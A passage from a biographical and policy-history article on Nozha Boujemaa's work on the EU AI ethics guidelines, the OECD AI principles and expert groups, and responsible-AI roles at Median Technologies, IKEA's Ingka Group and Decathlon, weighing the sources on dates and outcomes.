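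Smuha had answers to most of this. In the revised guidelines, trustworthiness concerns the people and processes around a system as well as the machine. That answers the conceptual point reasonably well, though a voluntary document can't make a dishonest company comply. On red lines, she pointed out that the final text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. This is a real limit, but the developer decides when it applies, so it is much weaker than Metzinger wanted and more open to dispute than a ban on scoring citizens would have been.

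She also thought it unfair to blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines when the Commission had asked for exactly that. Every member, including Metzinger, signed the final text, though each had the right to publish a dissent. Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document of its kind in the world. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group did not use, wrote that he shared both Metzinger's disappointment and his view that the guidelines had some value.

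### From guidelines to the AI Act

O'Sullivan coordinated the group's second report, which followed on 26 June 2019, almost five months after Boujemaa left. O'Sullivan's *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI* lists the report's 33 recommendations, including one to consider new regulation where existing law did not protect people well enough. According to Smuha, the report also asked the Commission to consider making traceability, auditability and checks before use compulsory for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. This is the strongest reply to the charge of ethics washing, because the group that wrote the voluntary guidelines later suggested turning parts of them into law.

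Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. In February 2020 the Commission published a policy paper instead, and two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission nevertheless credits the seven requirements with guiding its legislative work.

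The resulting AI Act became law in 2024, and its preamble refers to the guidelines and their seven requirements. Its legal duties depend on how risky a use of AI is, whereas the guidelines were for AI in general. The Act also bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, which partly enacts one of Metzinger's red lines. Those bans have applied since February 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The guidelines did not prevent binding rules, but the rules came five years later, and Metzinger's complaints had included delay.

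### The OECD

Boujemaa worked on similar questions at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. In 2018 its digital policy committee formed an informal expert group to do preparatory work for a set of AI principles, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The group had more than 50 members, from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and elsewhere. It produced a shared description of AI systems and the stages of their life cycle, which informed the principles the OECD adopted on 22 May 2019.

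AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that all 36 OECD members and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, had adopted the principles. Under the principles, AI should be robust, safe, fair and trustworthy. They are not law, but they have a wider reach than the EU guidelines. The OECD revised them in May 2024.

Boujemaa's role here is harder to establish. According to her OECD profile, she "coordinated the work on Trustworthy AI principles", and according to her World Retail Congress biography, she co-chaired the group that defined them. The OECD's list of participants names Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, as chair of the expert group. She may have coordinated part of its work, but the word "co-chaired" is not enough to show that she ran the whole group with him.

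Her next role is better documented. In 2020 the OECD created a standing network of AI experts, and Boujemaa co-chaired its working group on implementing trustworthy AI, according to her profile. The OECD page for the successor group, *Working Group on Tools & Accountability*, lists her under "Former co-chairs and members", with her IKEA post. Andrea Renda, who had also been on the AI HLEG, is listed second.

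The group met online ten times and produced the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021). Many AI principles existed by then, and organisations that wanted to follow them had to choose among very different tools. The report offered a framework for comparing these tools, which it sorted into technical tools, such as software for detecting bias; procedures, such as codes of conduct and risk management; and education, such as staff training. Organisations could use the framework to judge which tool suited their case and how well it supported the OECD principles. The OECD's *From principles to practice* explained that they could also submit their own tools to a public database. The database was similar to the archive of testing tools that Inria had planned for TransAlgo, but it covered much more than testing.

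Her profile also lists her as co-chair of the expert group on AI risk and accountability, and in groups on AI incidents, on data and privacy, and on AI futures. These groups advise the OECD informally, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), so a co-chair can influence what governments read but doesn't decide policy. The risk group focuses on technical metrics, according to the World Retail Congress biography, which suits her years of experience measuring how well search systems worked.

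### The French prime minister's committee

According to the same biography, Boujemaa belongs to an inter-ministerial committee of AI experts that advises the French prime minister. The government set up the committee in September 2023, with the economist Philippe Aghion and the former telecoms executive Anne Bouverot as chairs. In March 2024 it reported with 25 recommendations, most of them about helping France catch up in AI. It wanted the state to train the public and the workforce in AI, create a large investment fund, expand computing power and make data easier to use. It also proposed a world organisation to assess and oversee AI systems.

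## Industry posts at Median Technologies, IKEA and Decathlon, from 2019

Boujemaa moved into industry in January 2019 as Chief Science and Innovation Officer of Median Technologies, a French company that analyses medical images for cancer drug trials. Median Technologies (2018) announced the appointment on 13 December 2018 and listed her post as vice-chair of the AI HLEG among her credentials. She joined the executive team under Fredrik Brag, the chief executive and chairman. Her main responsibility was iBiopsy, a platform for finding signs of disease in scans. She oversaw its scientific direction and its partnerships with universities and other companies.

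### iBiopsy

In an ordinary biopsy, a doctor removes a small piece of tissue for a laboratory to examine. The procedure is invasive, and the sample may not be typical of the whole tumour. iBiopsy is meant to get some of the same information from a scan. Software measures many features of the image and searches for those that correlate with a particular disease, its severity or the patient's response to treatment. A feature that reliably does so is called a biomarker. The diameter of a tumour is a familiar example, but software can also measure features that a radiologist would struggle to quantify, such as how uneven the tissue looks.

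Boujemaa said the platform would combine predictive analytics, unsupervised machine learning and large-scale search across different kinds of data. She knew the last two well from IMEDIA, where her team had grouped unlabelled photographs and searched large collections for similar ones. The same approach could in principle use a patient's scan to find earlier patients with similar-looking tumours, so that a doctor could see how they had fared.

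A medical product needs much stronger evidence than an image search engine. Someone searching for a photograph of a boat can see at once when a result is wrong, but a patient can't tell whether a pattern in a scan predicts cancer. Researchers therefore have to test the pattern on people whose scans they didn't use to find it.

She also described the project as responsible AI, "robust, trustworthy and at the service of human well-being". This is close to the language of the guidelines she was coordinating at the time, but she didn't say what Median would do differently. She said this before starting the job, so it is evidence of what attracted her to it, not of how the company later developed iBiopsy.

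She became an expert professor and board member at aivancity in 2020. Her CV on the aivancity page lists Median as her current employer and does not mention IKEA, so she was probably at Median until at least 2020. It also lists her as a "Chronicler in Artificial Intelligence" at *Le Monde* from 2018, evidently a mistranslation of *chroniqueur* (columnist).

### What IKEA had before she arrived

Boujemaa then joined Ingka Group, which accounts for about 90 per cent of IKEA's retail sales. As Global Vice President for Digital Ethics and Responsible AI, she had to turn principles like those she had worked on in Brussels and at the OECD into rules for shops, warehouses and websites in more than 30 countries.

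Her exact dates are uncertain. In its report for the financial year that ended in August 2022, Ingka Group said it had been nominated to co-chair the OECD's expert group on implementing trustworthy AI. This appears to be Boujemaa's seat, which would mean she had joined the company by then. She certainly held the post in November 2022, and a speaker page for a 2023 OECD event still listed her IKEA title. By April 2024 she was at Decathlon.

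IKEA's work on data ethics began earlier. Ingka Group launched a "Customer Data Promise" on 30 January 2020, under its chief digital officer, Barbara Martin Coppola (Ingka Group, 2020). She said that companies had long collected customers' information "because they could", and that Ingka was now asking whether they should. The main product was to be a control panel in the IKEA app, where customers could change their data settings and the feed of ideas they saw. Ingka planned to release it that April in five European countries. Linkomies, in *IKEA invests in data ethics*, added Canada to the list and reported that Sweden, Japan, the United States and China would follow.

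The promise impressed some outsiders. DataEthics.eu's *IKEA Gives Users Big Promises on Privacy and Data Ethics* suggested that Ingka might become one of the main role models in the field. But the promise dealt with customers' control over their own data, and a company can keep such a promise while using a biased algorithm to choose its staff.

### Dating the digital ethics policy

Sources give three different years for Ingka's first digital ethics policy. *IKEA's approach to delivering ethical AI for all* (Kelly, 2024), an account of a talk by the later chief digital officer Parag Parekh, dates it to 2019. The company's 2023 announcement of its position on AI, *How IKEA is approaching AI for the benefit of all*, gives 2020. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's report on that announcement, *Ikea stores owner Ingka Group makes commitment*, gives 2022.

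The annual report for 2022 is the best evidence, because Ingka wrote it closest to the event. According to it, the company introduced a new "Policy on Digital Ethics & Responsible AI" in June 2022, building on previous work. A date of 2019 is hard to believe, since Ingka described its promise of January 2020 as its first step towards a set of principles. There is more support for 2020, which Francesco Marzoni, Ingka's head of data, also gave as the year of the company's commitment to responsible AI in Partnership on AI's *Three minutes with Ingka Group*. Ingka therefore probably had an earlier commitment or policy from 2020, and the policy it used in Boujemaa's time dates from June 2022.

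Ingka didn't say who wrote the policy, but it aligned the text with the EU's Ethics Guidelines and the OECD principles, both of which Boujemaa had worked on. It also drew on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. The summary in Ingka Group's 2025 report clearly reflects the EU guidelines, covering six of their seven requirements: human agency, fairness, privacy, transparency, sustainability and technical robustness. It omits accountability, although the company had promised "accountable decision-making" in 2023.

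### How Ingka reviews its uses of AI

The review system took several years to build. In the year to August 2023, the digital ethics team met more than 600 of the company's leaders to explain the policy and tried out a tool for assessing the risks of new technologies. Ingka Group acknowledged in that year's report that the pace of technological change made the policy hard to apply.

In October 2023 Ingka announced an AI task force, formed earlier that year, with members from the digital ethics team, the digital and legal departments and human resources, among others. The task force was to ensure that every AI project followed the company's ethical guidelines. Ingka also promised to be open with people about how AI interacted with them, to assess how new technology would affect jobs, and to base decisions on risk at every stage of a system's life.

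Suppose an IKEA country office wants software that ranks job applicants. Under the later system, an outside supplier needs Ingka's approval to use AI in its work for the company. The software goes into an inventory of AI systems, with a clear owner, and specialists classify it by risk. They would probably class it as high-risk, because the EU's AI Act treats most recruitment software that way. Ingka may then forbid it, because the company bans several uses that the Act would allow under conditions. Otherwise, staff assess the risks, such as unfair treatment of older applicants, take steps to reduce them and monitor the software in use.

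Much of this came after Boujemaa left. Ingka set up the inventory and assessment process in the year to August 2025. IKEA's job advertisement *Digital Ethics Specialist* (March 2025) was for someone early in their career who would help develop the register, classify each system and work with product teams on measures of fairness and robustness. By then the work belonged to a team called "AI Adoption and Governance", so the same team both encouraged the company to use AI and set limits on it.

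### The plan to train 30,000 staff

The October 2023 announcement also included a plan to teach more than 30,000 employees about AI in 2024. Ingka Group's *IKEA Retail unleashes AI revolution* repeats the figure and adds 500 leaders. The courses included an introduction open to everyone and "Algorithmic Training for Ethics", and leaders had "AI Exploration Days" on how AI could serve the business.

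Ingka later reported that 11,062 people had taken its training in digital ethics and responsible AI between the 2023 financial year and August 2025. Of these, 6,886 took it in the final year, so only 4,176 had taken it before September 2024. Some employees may have taken a general AI course that these figures exclude, but by this count, eight months after the deadline, the company had reached little more than a third of its target.

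Ingka's own pages consistently give the training target as 30,000, which makes it the safer figure. Kelly and Retail Technology Innovation Hub both give 3,000, which Ingka would have comfortably exceeded. Two separate outlets are unlikely to have dropped the same zero by chance, so they may have used an earlier version of the announcement. Ingka has since removed the target from its published list, and its *Governance* summary for 2025 confirms that it has no current target for digital trust.

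### Her article on digital trust

Boujemaa gave her own view of this work in *Nozha Boujemaa shares her views on WEF Digital Trust Report*, an article published on Ingka's website on 18 November 2022. In it she recommended *Earning Digital Trust*, a new report from the World Economic Forum, which holds the Davos meetings. She wasn't a neutral reviewer, since IKEA was a partner in the report and she sat on the steering committee of the initiative behind it.

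The report starts from a decline in public trust in digital technology, and sets out four steps for an organisation that wants to reverse it:

1. Leaders commit to the goal, and win support with a business case that compares costs and benefits.
2. They plan programmes around the main issues, such as security, privacy and oversight.
3. They build good practice into the organisation's staff, processes and technology.
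4. They monitor the programmes and adjust them as expectations and technologies change.

The report takes a practical approach, and its first step gives managers a commercial reason to act as well as a moral one. But if building trust has to be profitable, a company has less reason to protect people when the harm is hard to see and unlikely to lose it customers.

Boujemaa then said that IKEA would set company-wide goals for trustworthy algorithms, build the necessary tools into Ingka's data platform and work with other organisations. The most concrete plan was a customer-service trial that would let the company observe its data and trace where they had come from and gone. She had worked on a version of this problem at TransAlgo, but TransAlgo aimed to let outsiders test algorithms, while the IKEA trial was meant to make the company more efficient and give it better control of customer data.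 Ingka didn't mention the trial in its account of digital trust for that year.

She called leaders "vital" but argued that trust "isn't just down to our leaders", and that companies, policymakers, civil society and individuals should all call out misuse and help find solutions. This is sensible up to a point. Customers and employees often notice a fault before managers do, but they have less power to act on it. A customer can complain that a chatbot gave her bad advice, but she can't inspect its records or switch it off, and someone who never learns that an algorithm rejected him can't report it. Sharing the task works only if the company tells people when it uses AI and lets them challenge the result.

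### Did the measures change anything?

Almost all the evidence comes from Ingka itself. Its most specific example is Billie, a chatbot that took over many simple customer enquiries. Ingka said in its 2023 report that this had freed 8,500 customer-support staff for more skilled work, and that the company had retrained them in areas such as remote interior design and sales. The retraining fits Ingka's promise to consider the effect of AI on jobs, but it also makes commercial sense, and the company didn't say that the digital ethics team had influenced the decision.

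Ingka's ban on several uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk is a stronger sign, because enforcing it would stop some projects. The company doesn't name the uses in its report, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave up anything it wanted. It has also required employees to complete training before they use My AI Portal, its new generative AI tool, which is a definite but modest change in practice. Ingka reported both measures after Boujemaa had left.

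Ingka published better evidence about its supplier checks than about its AI work. In the 2023 financial year, it carried out 200 reviews of high-risk suppliers against its code of conduct and reported that 36 per cent of the reviews found breaches of mandatory rules. It gave no comparable figures for AI, such as how many systems it had checked, changed or refused. External auditors verified some of that year's other data, including greenhouse gas emissions and equal pay, but not the digital ethics figures.

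### Decathlon

By 17 April 2024 Boujemaa was Global Vice President for AI Innovation and Trust at Decathlon, the French sports retailer. The World Retail Congress listed her under that title as a speaker in a session on what retailers should welcome, fear and plan for in AI. Martin Coppola, who had launched IKEA's data promise, had joined Decathlon in March 2022 and became its chief executive, according to INSEAD's *Barbara Martin-Coppola MBA'05J*. Her arrival may have influenced Boujemaa's move, but this is a guess.

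At Decathlon, Boujemaa helps to develop AI as well as to make it trustworthy. According to an undated speaker biography from a technology event, she is in charge of research on generative AI for customers. Her longer title also describes a broader job than "Digital Trust Officer", the title in her OECD profile, which suggests that she checks other people's systems. Working on development lets her raise problems before a product is finished, when they are cheaper to fix. However, she may have to judge her own programme, which an outside reviewer could do more independently.

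Decathlon's "Responsible AI" team also builds products. *Pratyush Sinha*, AI & Data Analytics Network's notice for a conference talk in April 2026, credits the team with a generative AI search tool that it describes as cheaper than Google's and better in "key areas". The tool uses small models that can run on ordinary processors, and Decathlon plans to extend it to 80 countries. The notice gives no test results to support the comparison. It also doesn't mention Boujemaa, so it isn't clear whether she worked on the tool, though it is close to her old field of image retrieval.

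The April 2024 session is the latest dated evidence that she worked at Decathlon. The OECD and aivancity pages still list her there, but both are undated, and the aivancity page also lists Median as her current employer.
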